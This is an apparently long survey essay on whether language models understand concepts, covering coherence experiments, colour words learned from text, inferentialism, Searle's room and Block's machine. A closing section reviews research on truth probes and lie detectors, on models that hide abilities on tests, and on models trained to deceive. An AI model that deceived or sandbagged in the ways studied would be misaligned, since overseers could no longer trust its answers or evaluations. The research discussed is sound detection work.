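A model that gets haikus wrong might have a mistaken but stable idea of them, like the person who counts eight syllables, or no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. They then asked the same model, in a separate conversation, whether each one was an example of the concept. They doubled the share of answers that disagreed with the original labels, so that 1 again means no better than chance, and called the result incoherence.

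The reported overall scores range from 0.02 to 0.64. GPT-4o had the highest, which means that its answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 overall and 1.04 in game theory, which is slightly worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03.

Mancoridis and colleagues take these results to show that models fail partly because their understanding of a concept is inconsistent. This is plausible for GPT-4o, but it can't explain much of DeepSeek-R1's failure rate, because R1's answers were rarely inconsistent. Most of its mistakes must have another cause, perhaps a stable misunderstanding or the generating tasks' extra conditions, which this test left out.

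Incoherence is also a problem for the formal theory, in which an interpretation assigns each poem a single verdict. If GPT-4o writes a poem as a haiku and then denies that it is one, it has given two verdicts on the same poem, and it's unclear which belongs to its interpretation. The theory fits the person with the wrong syllable count better than it fits the failures the experiment found.

Another test starts with MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade its answers, along with versions in which it had deliberately introduced a subtle mistake. Claude, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong. The average failure rate was 31%, reported as 0.62 after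 doubling.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe this figure as a lower bound on potemkins. They argue that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, whereas a wrong answer that the model accepts goes unnoticed. But such an error doesn't always show that the model misunderstands the concept. The question may be ambiguous, the model may have slipped in its reasoning, or its attempt to introduce a mistake may have left the answer correct. The figure is a lower bound on errors of some kind, and the study doesn't show how many are conceptual.

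Producing and judging may also be partly separate skills in language models. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a 2024 report that GPT-4 and other models often could not answer questions about AI-generated text or images. *UQ* (2025) found that the gap between answering hard questions and checking answers tended to widen as models became more capable, and that models that were better at answering were not always better at checking. Most people can recognise a good sonnet more easily than they can write one, but they less often write a sonnet and then judge that it isn't one.

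### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the define-and-apply test on the leading models of 2026, so its failure rates may be well out of date. The closest thing to a follow-up is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts drawn from exam questions and professional tasks. As before, each model had to produce something and then judge it.

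The models labeled as valid 94% of the examples they had written with that intention, and labeled as invalid 83% of those they had deliberately made invalid. The rate for invalid examples was 96% for GPT-5, 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, 84% for GPT-5.2 and only 28% for Mistral Large. The samples are small, with standard errors of 3 to 9 percentage points. On the 2025 study's scale, the two averages correspond to an incoherence of about 0.23, compared with 0.22 for the earlier models.

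The tests differ too much for us to conclude that nothing had improved. GPT-4o had the worst incoherence score in 2025, but in the new study it was among the most consistent models on several of the tests with examples. One possible reason is that the consistent answer in all these tests was "yes", so a model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. In the 2025 test, half of the items were meant to be non-examples. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

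The models did much worse at identifying gaps in their own explanations. They had to generate a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, for instance that 11 is prime because neither 2 nor 3 divides it, and then classify the reasoning as complete or incomplete. The classification was consistent with the first step only 46% of the time.

Some disagreement between a model's answers may be harmless. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) looks for contradictions between answers and rates frontier models highly. It points out that a perfectly coherent model can give varying answers if a question is ambiguous or if the model has no preference between the options. A slant rhyme, for example, is a near rhyme, and a person might also offer a borderline case and later reject it. But when Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their tests five times each, about 92% of the results matched the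 most common result for that test, so most of the disagreements were not random.

A model can be perfectly consistent and still have the wrong concept. Someone who thinks haikus have 5-8-5 syllables will write such poems and approve of them every time. In medicine, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more mistakes from a set confirmed by physicians, even after allowing for the models' scores on a medical exam. But they compared few models, and within a single model, consistency about a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The cause of the correlation across models is unknown, but a model that approves of nearly everything it writes would look consistent and miss its own errors.

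Developers can also train a model so that its answers agree with its own judgements of them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) reports that even frontier models may be likely to produce answers that they then judge to be wrong. Its training method raised the correlation between producing and judging by up to 27 points over the best earlier method. The method allows for some correct answers being more common than others. A model asked for a mammal should be more likely to say "dog" than "okapi", though both are right. Besides increasing agreement, the training made the models better at producing correct answers. To use agreement as evidence that such a model has a concept, researchers would have to test it on concepts the training did not cover and check its judgements against an independent answer key.

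## Colour words learned from text: functional and inferential role

A definition of a colour word is little help to anyone who doesn't already know the colour. A dictionary may define red as the colour of blood, and a language model can repeat this and apply it consistently without having encountered blood or anything else red. Yet someone blind from birth can learn, mostly from what other people say, that red is closer to orange than to green and that a red ball can't also be green all over. Perhaps understanding "red" is largely a matter of knowing how it relates to other words, which a model could learn from text.

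This idea descends from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its functional role rather than by what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and makes us wince and avoid the cause. A creature with silicon chips instead of neurons could be in pain if it had a state with that role. Conceptual role semantics, which the philosopher Ned Block defended in the 1980s, extends this view to meaning. It holds that a concept gets its content from its role in thinking, including which other thoughts lead to it and which it leads to.

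Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this theory in 2022 to argue that language models can have meaningful concepts. According to Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), they think models learn how expressions relate to each other but not what the expressions refer to. They add that many meaningful words have no obvious referent. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to anything one can point at, since a country could issue stamps of clear glass or sell them entirely online. "Red" is a harder case for the theory, because part of its role is to describe what we see.

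### Colour similarity from text

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether models trained only on text represent colours as similar when people see them as similar. They measured perceived similarity using CIELAB, a colour space with three coordinates (lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow) in which distances correspond to perceived differences. In an earlier study, 51 Americans had named 330 coloured chips. For each of the 18 most common colour words, Abdou and colleagues averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the chips given that name. They also recorded the activations of BERT and two similar models for the same words in sentences such as "the skirt is red".

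Eighteen words form 153 pairs, and one can ask of any two pairs which is the more similar. For example, red and orange may be closer than blue and yellow. The researchers scored the match between a model and human vision with Kendall's τ, which is roughly

τ = share of comparisons that agree − share that disagree

BERT's best layer reached a correlation of 0.24, which means about 62% of comparisons agreed. This match is modest but better than chance, and the correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. In both BERT and human vision, violet was close to purple, lavender, pink and orange, and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups often differed. A much simpler method, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23.

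Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the models' activations to the CIELAB coordinates. They scored each map by the share of variance it explained minus the share explained with shuffled colours. BERT scored 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, while counts of which words occur near each other scored 0.70 to 0.72. So ordinary word statistics contain a good deal of information about colour, and the larger models added only a little. Warm colours matched human vision better than cool ones did, and words that often occur in fixed phrases, as "red" does in "red tape", tended to match it less well.

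In that experiment, the researchers supplied the map between words and colours. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could work out the rest of such a map from a few examples. They gave GPT-3 colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows. Pure red is (255, 0, 0). The examples were primary and secondary colours and shades of red, and the model had to name other colours, such as navy blue, from their codes.

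Web pages contain many tables of RGB codes, so GPT-3 might have memorised the answers. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the distances between colours the same. They compare this to being lost in the woods. If someone points east and calls it north, you will take west to be south, because you know how the directions relate. In another condition, they assigned the codes at random.

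| Codes | First answer right | One of three answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 23% | 34% |
| Rotated | 21% | 36% |
| Random | 11% | 13% |

GPT-3 was wrong most of the time, even with generous scoring that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But it did about as well with rotated codes as with real ones, which memorisation can't explain. The smaller GPT-2 models never got more than 11% right on their first answer, even with real codes.

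If GPT-3 can fit its colour words to the rotated codes as easily as to the correct ones, then the examples in the prompt, not the relations it used, determined which colour was red. Similarly, the sums that the small transformer learned in modular addition did not determine which symbol stood for 1. Human colour space is not perfectly symmetrical, so a detailed enough set of relations might single out the right match, but GPT-3 gave no sign of having such a set.

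### Smelling flowers

Colour is only one sensory domain, and people talk about it a lot. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people and models on about 4,442 words. Human volunteers had rated the words on 18 properties, such as how exciting "flower" is and how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or by moving the torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the same words with nearly the same instructions.

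People also disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They made 72 comparisons, one for each of the four models on each of the 18 properties.

| Type of property | Comparisons with no sign that the model agreed less |
|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
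| Movement | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the last two rows. GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, and the models with visual training were closer to people on properties related to vision. This suggests that images helped, though GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways.

These ratings are limited evidence about whether a model understands "red". A model could correctly rate both red and green as experienced mainly by sight and still confuse the two. The models also had to estimate how people would rate the words, so the study tested the models' knowledge of human experience. A model could have much of this knowledge without having any experience, just as a person with no sense of smell can know that roses are fragrant.

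### The parrot that says "red"

Suppose a parrot learns to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as a person would. It has the connection with colours that a text-only model lacks, but few people would say that it understands the word. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, who made this example well known, the parrot does not know what follows from its remark. For Brandom (2018), people who understand a claim know what they commit themselves to by making it, what would entitle them to it, and what is incompatible with it. In a conversation, speakers track each other's commitments and entitlements, much as players keep score in a game.

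Inferentialism holds that a claim's meaning is its inferential role. Unlike most versions of conceptual role semantics, it concerns what speakers ought to infer rather than what they actually infer. Someone who says that a ball is red is committed to its being coloured, even if they deny that it is.

Simonelli's *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (2023) discusses the sentence "the ball is red" in detail. The first four rows of this checklist follow that discussion, and the last two extend it.

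| Question about "the ball is red" | An answer that shows understanding |
|---|---|
| What does it commit the speaker to? | The ball is coloured |
| What follows if the cube is pink? | The ball is darker than the cube |
| What does it rule out? | The ball is green |
| What would entitle someone to say it? | The ball is scarlet |
| What would cast doubt on it? | The only light in the room was red |
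| What does it leave open? | Whether the ball is heavy |

Language models can answer questions like these. Søgaard points out that they match or exceed people at recognising which sentences follow from others and which words are more general, and he finds it odd to deny that they have learned inferential relations. But the training text is full of remarks about red things, so each correct answer on its own proves little. A harder test would introduce an invented colour word, such as "mip" for a shade between red and purple, and go through the checklist with it.

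The answers also have to stay consistent as the conversation develops. If the model learns that the only light was red and withdraws its claim about the ball, it should also withdraw the conclusion that the ball is darker than the cube, unless it has another reason for that conclusion. Brandom describes this as scorekeeping, and a model that answers each question separately could fail at it. This is worth testing directly, given the earlier finding that models can define a concept and then misapply it.

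Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried something similar with a language model's answer. Muhammad listed the commitments in the answer, had the model switch to more moral vocabulary, and then presented a hypothetical finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but, in Muhammad's words, it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". This was a close reading of a single case, so we don't know how common the problem is.

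### From seeing to saying, and from saying to doing

The checklist concerns only how claims relate to other claims. Wilfrid Sellars, whose work Brandom builds on, distinguished three kinds of transition in the use of language:

- Entry: someone sees a red ball and says "the ball is red".
- Inference: she concludes that the ball is coloured.
- Exit: she decides to fetch the red ball and does so.

The parrot makes only entry transitions, while a text-only model makes only moves within language, because everything it receives and produces is text. RGB codes don't change this, since they are also symbols, although a screen can turn them into colours. A multimodal model that describes a photograph of a red ball seems to make an entry transition. If it also controls a robot that fetches the ball on request, it makes an exit transition too.

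Image generators are a less clear case. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, discusses the request for a "red circle on the sea". A program that chooses from three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds can make only 27 pictures, and can succeed by matching words to a menu. A trained generator produces a different red, circle and sea each time, and Havlík takes this as support for attributing understanding to it. The generator does connect the word to the colour more flexibly than the menu program. But a good picture does not show that it could draw any of the conclusions on the checklist, and it might only be doing the reverse of what the parrot does, producing the colour in response to the word.

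If understanding "red" requires all three kinds of transition, text-only models don't understand it. Many readers of Brandom think his theory requires all three. Simonelli objects that such a theory would be circular. It is supposed to explain what "red" means through the rules for using the word, but one of those rules would be that someone who sees a red thing may call it "red". To apply that rule, we already have to know what red things are.

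Simonelli's alternative counts only inferences between claims, but includes claims about what other people can see. If the ball is red, the light is good and the ball is in front of Ann, then Ann is in a position to see that it is red. If she can also see colours, we may conclude that she sees, and therefore knows, that the ball is red. A colour-blind person can follow this reasoning without seeing the ball's colour, and a text-only model might be able to follow it too. On this account, a lack of vision would limit how the model can find out that a ball is red, but would not necessarily prevent it from knowing what "red" means.

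Simonelli argues that colour words are still connected to the world on this account, because people learn the colour of a ball by looking, and light, brains and balls explain why speakers follow the rules they do. A theory of meaning doesn't have to mention those things when it states the rules. This reply works well for a community in which most speakers can see. Its implications for a model are less clear, because the explanation of the model's colour inferences depends on other people's vision.

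The philosopher Michael Kremer takes a middle position. He holds that a concept needs both its inferential connections and its application to things in experience, and that neither explains the other. By this standard, the parrot and the text-only model each have half of a concept. Connecting the model to a camera could supply its missing half, but if a separate program processes the picture and sends the model the word "red", the combined system, rather than the model alone, gets from the picture to the word.

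### Searle's room and Block's machine

The best-known argument against machine understanding is John Searle's 1980 Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside send in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters in the book and hands back the ones it prescribes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone asks what colour a ripe tomato is, he hands back the character for "red" without knowing that the question was about tomatoes. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

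Kim lists the standard replies to Searle's Chinese room argument in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*. According to the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese, and Searle is only a part of it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not know what any of the characters meant. The robot reply would connect the room to cameras and limbs, which amounts to adding Sellars's entries and exits. Searle thought the camera signals would just be more symbols to him. In a third reply, the program simulates a Chinese speaker's brain.

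Functionalists generally favour the systems reply. They ask whether the whole system has states with the right roles, and what the man in the room knows matters no more to that than what a single neuron knows. Searle's answer does not refute this, but it highlights how strange it is to say that a man and a book together know something the man does not.

Kim argues that Searle's Chinese room story is persuasive in large part because it pictures a fixed rulebook, in which the symbols for "mountain" and "river" have no systematic relation to each other. In trained networks, words with related meanings have related activations, as violet and purple do in BERT. Kim does not claim that this refutes Searle or that models understand. A defender of Searle could reply that a person could carry out all of a network's multiplications by hand and still learn no Chinese.

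Havlík goes further and treats the success of neural networks as empirical evidence against Searle, who had suggested that abilities such as recognising a face might depend on the biology of the brain. That success undermines Searle's suggestion but not his Chinese room argument, in which he assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect.

Block's (1981) look-up machine is a more direct objection to the checklist. It stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and replies with the next line of one that begins like the current conversation. Like the table of all Othello games, it would answer every question correctly. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

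Language models can't be look-up tables of this kind. If there were only ten sensible ways to continue at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Søgaard adds that most models are too small to memorise even their training text, so they need some other way of predicting it. But Block's conclusion still stands. A perfect score on the checklist would not be sufficient for understanding, though it might be good evidence of it in any system that could actually exist.

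Functionalists can accept this, because functional roles include what happens inside a system. When a person believes that a ball is red, that one belief leads her both to say that it is coloured and to deny that it is green. In Block's machine, the two answers are separate entries with nothing in common. The earlier experiments that looked for a common cause behind many answers are therefore relevant to functionalism as well as to tacit knowledge.

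In 1978 Block also described a case meant to trouble functionalists, in which the population of China uses two-way radios to reproduce the organisation of a brain. All the functional roles would be present, but it seems possible that the system would have no experience. Someone who thinks that understanding "red" includes knowing what red looks like would then deny that the system fully understands the word. They would also have to deny that people who have never seen colours fully understand it, even though Xu and colleagues mention studies finding that people born with limited vision represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. It seems more accurate to say that people who have never seen red understand the word but lack one way of thinking about the colour.

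### How many inferences matter?

If a word's meaning depends on its inferential role, it is hard to say which inferences belong to that role. Someone who believes that all red balls are for cricket will draw a conclusion from "The ball is red" that other people won't. If every such difference changed the meaning of "red", no two people would mean the same thing by it, and even a small update to a model would alter the meaning of all its words. Holism is the view that every such difference does change the meaning, and many philosophers consider it the main problem for theories like Block's and Brandom's.

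Sellars accepted a strong form of holism. Simonelli quotes him as writing that, in an important sense, nobody has any concept of the observable properties of physical objects without having all such concepts. Simonelli doubts that the truth is quite so radical, but agrees that having any colour concept requires more than concepts of colours and shapes. The rules about Ann, for instance, already involve light, position and eyesight.

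One reply is that only some inferences belong to the meaning. The step from red to coloured would count and the belief about cricket would not. This fits our ordinary judgements, but there is no generally accepted way to tell which inferences belong. Another reply is that two speakers can share a concept if their inferences are similar enough. Understanding then comes in degrees, as is implicitly assumed in the colour studies that measure how closely a model's colour space matches ours. On this view, a model should not fail the checklist for one odd belief about red things. Thinking that a ball can be red and green all over would count more heavily against it, because so many other inferences depend on red excluding green.

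### What connects the word with the colour

Inferences may explain how "red" relates to "green" without explaining why "red" is about a colour at all. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that the problem applies to language models, because a system that has only the forms of language cannot learn what they mean.

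Søgaard compares five positions in this debate. The last column applies each of them to "red".

| Position | Who holds it | What it implies for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| No meaning | Searle; Bender and Koller | The model only arranges the word among others |
| Inferential meaning only | Rapaport; Piantadosi and Hill | The model grasps that red excludes green, but its word refers to nothing |
| Reference through structure | Pavlick; Søgaard's earlier work | The word refers to red because its place among colour words mirrors red's place among colours |
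| Reference through communication | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen | The word refers to red because the model got it from people who used it for red things |
| Reference for chatbots only | Butlin; Mollo and Millière | The word refers to red once human feedback has shaped the model |

Søgaard thinks that the first position reduces to the second, because models generalise to new text and so cannot have memorised all their inferences. This argument depends on a generous standard, by which having inferential meaning means having a world model, in the sense of a broad and partly interpretable network of concepts. A database such as WordNet can be a world model in this sense, though few people would say that it understands the words in it.

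The main argument for the third position comes from translation. Researchers can match the word representations of two languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary, without being given any translated words, because the representations have a similar shape. Representations from text and from images can also be matched. According to Søgaard, this would be impossible if models had learned only relations among words. However, this matching connects one representation with another, and Søgaard accepts that this is only a weak form of reference, not a connection with the world itself. Similar shapes may also not be enough to identify the right match, as GPT-3's success with rotated colours suggests.

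The fourth position does not require any match. A man is called James because his parents gave him the name and others picked it up from them, not because he resembles other people called James. In the same way, a model's "red" could refer to red because the people who wrote its training text were talking about red things. People rely on this kind of connection too, as when they talk about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects the comparison. It holds that neither deferring to other speakers nor the internal relations among concepts can replace the intentions that give words their meaning. It accepts that people can still gain true beliefs and knowledge from what models write.

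Even if deference secures reference, deference requires little understanding. A parrot that picked up "elm" from a botanist may be repeating a word for elms, but it doesn't know what elms are. This position therefore explains what a model's words are about better than it explains whether the model understands them.

Søgaard objects to the fifth position by imagining a model so good that human feedback changes none of its weights. The model would be identical before and after feedback, yet the fifth position implies that it refers to things only afterwards. This resembles the earlier objection to theories on which states get their functions through training. Søgaard's own position, the sixth, combines the third and fourth. It holds that colour words get their reference mainly from structure, and proper names mainly from communication.

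Interpretationism, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has beliefs and means things by its words if treating it as if it does is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a similar conclusion about language models without relying on interpretationism. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from everyday observations, such as the fact that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question normally requires understanding it, and knowing the answer requires having beliefs. They infer that models have the full range of these states, and they think critics should not overrule such observations by pointing to how the models work.

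If coherent behaviour is enough for understanding, as interpretationists hold, text-only models can understand "red" quite well. But incoherent behaviour then counts directly against them. When a model offers "soft" as a rhyme for "out" and then denies that the words rhyme, there may be no good answer to what it means by "rhyme". Interpretationists also have to decide whether Block's machine understands, since its behaviour is perfectly coherent. They can say that it does, which few people believe, or they can require something of its inner workings and give up the claim that coherent behaviour is enough.

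### Who answers for the claim?

Brandom's theory also requires speakers to take responsibility for their claims, about colour or anything else. If someone says that a ball is red, others can ask for their reasons, and can blame them for misleading people if the ball turns out to be green. Sellars called the setting in which we justify what we say "the logical space of reasons", and in 2026 philosophers were arguing about whether language models belong in it.

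*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that they do not. Sambrotta (2026) defends and extends this argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. The argument relies on a distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in line with one. Children learn to talk among people who correct them and treat them as answerable for what they say, whereas models learn which words are likely to follow which. Models may give reasons and retract claims when challenged, but Sambrotta thinks this only simulates assertion. He suggests calling such outputs "degenerate speech acts".

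Sambrotta also considers whether a chatbot could make assertions on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does. He rejects this because there is usually no identifiable person whose claims the chatbot would be making. He also rejects the view that models are like small children who have partly learned the rules, because he thinks models respond to a different kind of rule, statistical rules about words.

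Some inferentialists take the other side. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's theory suits language models because it explains meaning without starting from reference to the world. They find a source of norms in training with human feedback, in which people rank answers and the model changes accordingly. They admit that the theory fits awkwardly with networks that compute with numbers instead of sentences. Sambrotta cites Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (April 2026) as an example of the view that a system could understand concepts without conscious awareness. Sambrotta himself argues that models lack more than awareness, because nobody can hold them to anything they say.

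The contrast between statistical rules and rules of inference seems overstated. Representing what follows from what helps a model predict text well, just as learning to add reduced the small transformer's prediction error. Whether a model has learned to represent these inferences for "red" is an empirical question that its training method does not settle.

Responsibility is a separate matter. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that in conversations with models, only the human has commitments and accountability. People decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it. Fenoglio deliberately makes commitment depend on the speaker's position, so no behaviour, however sophisticated, could show that a model has undertaken one. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

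On this criterion, no experiment on probes, world models or consistency could count for or against a model. That may be right for assertion, which is partly a social act, like signing a contract. It is harder to accept for understanding, because a law that made chatbots answerable for their claims would not make them understand "red" any better. Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, similarly argues that these disputes conflate questions about meaning with questions about agency.

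A model that reliably tracks which claims a speaker would have to defend or give up after learning about the red lamp has at least learned the rules for commitments, whether or not anyone lets it make commitments of its own. Brandom might reply that a speaker can't grasp what a commitment is without ever having had one. But a person can learn the rules of chess, and know when a player has been checkmated, by watching other people's games.

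## Truth probes and test awareness: evidence behind safety claims

Someone who says that a green ball is red may be lying or mistaken, depending on what she believes. Safety researchers need to make the same distinction for language models. A model that fails a test of dangerous abilities may lack those abilities or be hiding them, and its wrong answers can look the same either way. Anyone who says that the model is hiding its abilities assumes that it knows the right answers.

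Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a model is lying. If a probe can read from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true, researchers can compare that reading with the model's output, and a mismatch would reveal a lie. This works only if the probe has found what the model represents as true. Many other properties of statements tend to correlate with truth, and the probe may have found one of those instead.

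### Probabilities that sum to one

An ordinary truth probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false. People can't provide labels for questions they can't answer, and the probe might only learn to predict what people think. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to one.

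They gave the model each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A linear probe turned the activations for each version into a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no". Training then made the following score as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term penalises the probe unless one probability is close to zero. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" versions from the activations of each "yes" version, and did the same for "no", to stop the probe from just detecting the word "yes".

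Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The most encouraging result came from UnifiedQA, one of the five models. When the prompt began with wrong answers to other questions, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model still seemed to encode the right answers, even though it gave more wrong ones.

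However, a probe can get a perfect score without tracking truth. The table compares a truth probe with one that outputs "yes" for every question about animals and "no" for everything else.

| Question | Truth probe (p₊, p₋) | Animal probe (p₊, p₋) |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Can penguins fly? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both probes get the best possible score, zero, on every question. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can also score zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that it would be linear, so they also ran experiments. In one, they randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to tell positive reviews from negative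 ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and many identified the added word perfectly.

In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, described as an expert. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion of the film instead of the review's. A plot of the activations showed that the model also distinguished positive from negative reviews, but less prominently. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods of this kind to have similar trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

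### Four standards for belief

Probes trained with labels have problems too. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy for probes trained on statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that accuracy dropped when they added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a dataset of common facts, it fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The unsupervised method was also fragile when they rephrased statements with negations.

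They propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. In the last column of the table, the examples for accuracy and coherence are theirs, and the other two were added for this report.

| Standard | A candidate does badly if | What could still pass this standard alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | it is often wrong about plain facts the model should know | "Most Westerners believe this" |
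| Coherence | it marks both a statement and its negation as true | "This is true in some other possible world" |
| Uniformity | it works for cities but not for numbers | "This is easy to check online" |
| Use | changing it makes no difference to what the model writes | A state that makes the model choose "are" over "is" |

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model succeeds. But researchers can measure it only on settled facts, and we would most like to know what a model thinks about unsettled questions, such as whether string theory is correct. Coherence can be tested on both. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not consider it both even and odd. Coherence also requires the same verdict on rephrased claims, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup."

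Uniformity would let researchers train a probe on statements about cities and then use it on a question whose answer they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this standard partly for our convenience. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every topic, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but we could do little with them. This is a good reason to want uniformity in a lie detector, but a weaker reason to deny that a less uniform model believes anything.

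To test use, a researcher can change the candidate state and see whether the model acts on the changed belief. Suppose a user wants the cheaper of two record players, which cost $50 and $75. If the researcher pushes the activations for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should start to recommend the more expensive one. This is harder to interpret than the experiments on verb endings, because a belief's effect on behavior depends on the model's aims. For example, a deceptive model can use the same true beliefs to mislead people that an honest model uses to inform them.

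Together, the standards exclude more alternatives than any one does alone. A state that controls verb endings fails the accuracy standard, as does one that tracks truth in another possible world, if that world differs from ours in the facts tested. A state that tracks whether most experts believe a claim is harder to exclude. It is usually accurate, mostly coherent and applies to every topic, and it would help a model predict text written by experts. Distinguishing it from the model's own view would require questions on which that view is likely to differ from the experts'.

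Later work may explain the trouble with negation. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues found two truth directions in the activations. One works for statements in general, while the other depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In the simplified case below, the second direction reverses for negated statements.

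| Statement | General direction | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe that uses the sum classifies affirmative statements perfectly but is useless on negated ones. Training data with only affirmative statements gives no reason to prefer the general direction to the sum. Finding the general direction helps with accuracy, coherence and uniformity, but does not show how the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) concluded that language models represent the world internally, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires.

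### Catching lies that researchers can verify

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, and they can only call an answer a lie if they know what the model believed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset in which an answer counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This assumes the model keeps its original belief while giving the wrong answer. But Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* (2026) that a model may sincerely adopt the false belief while it plays a role.

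Lies that come from training are even harder to verify. If developers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may say so by reflex, without any belief about the colour. It is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs that contradicted what they said.

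They therefore trained 13 models whose beliefs showed up in their written reasoning. One kind believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. Indirect questions like this are a good test of use and uniformity, because a habit of denying knowledge would not affect French grammar. In new scenarios, the gender models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief 78% of the time.

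Three detectors that worked well on models instructed to lie did much worse on these trained models. Each figure is a median of scores that average two rates, the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
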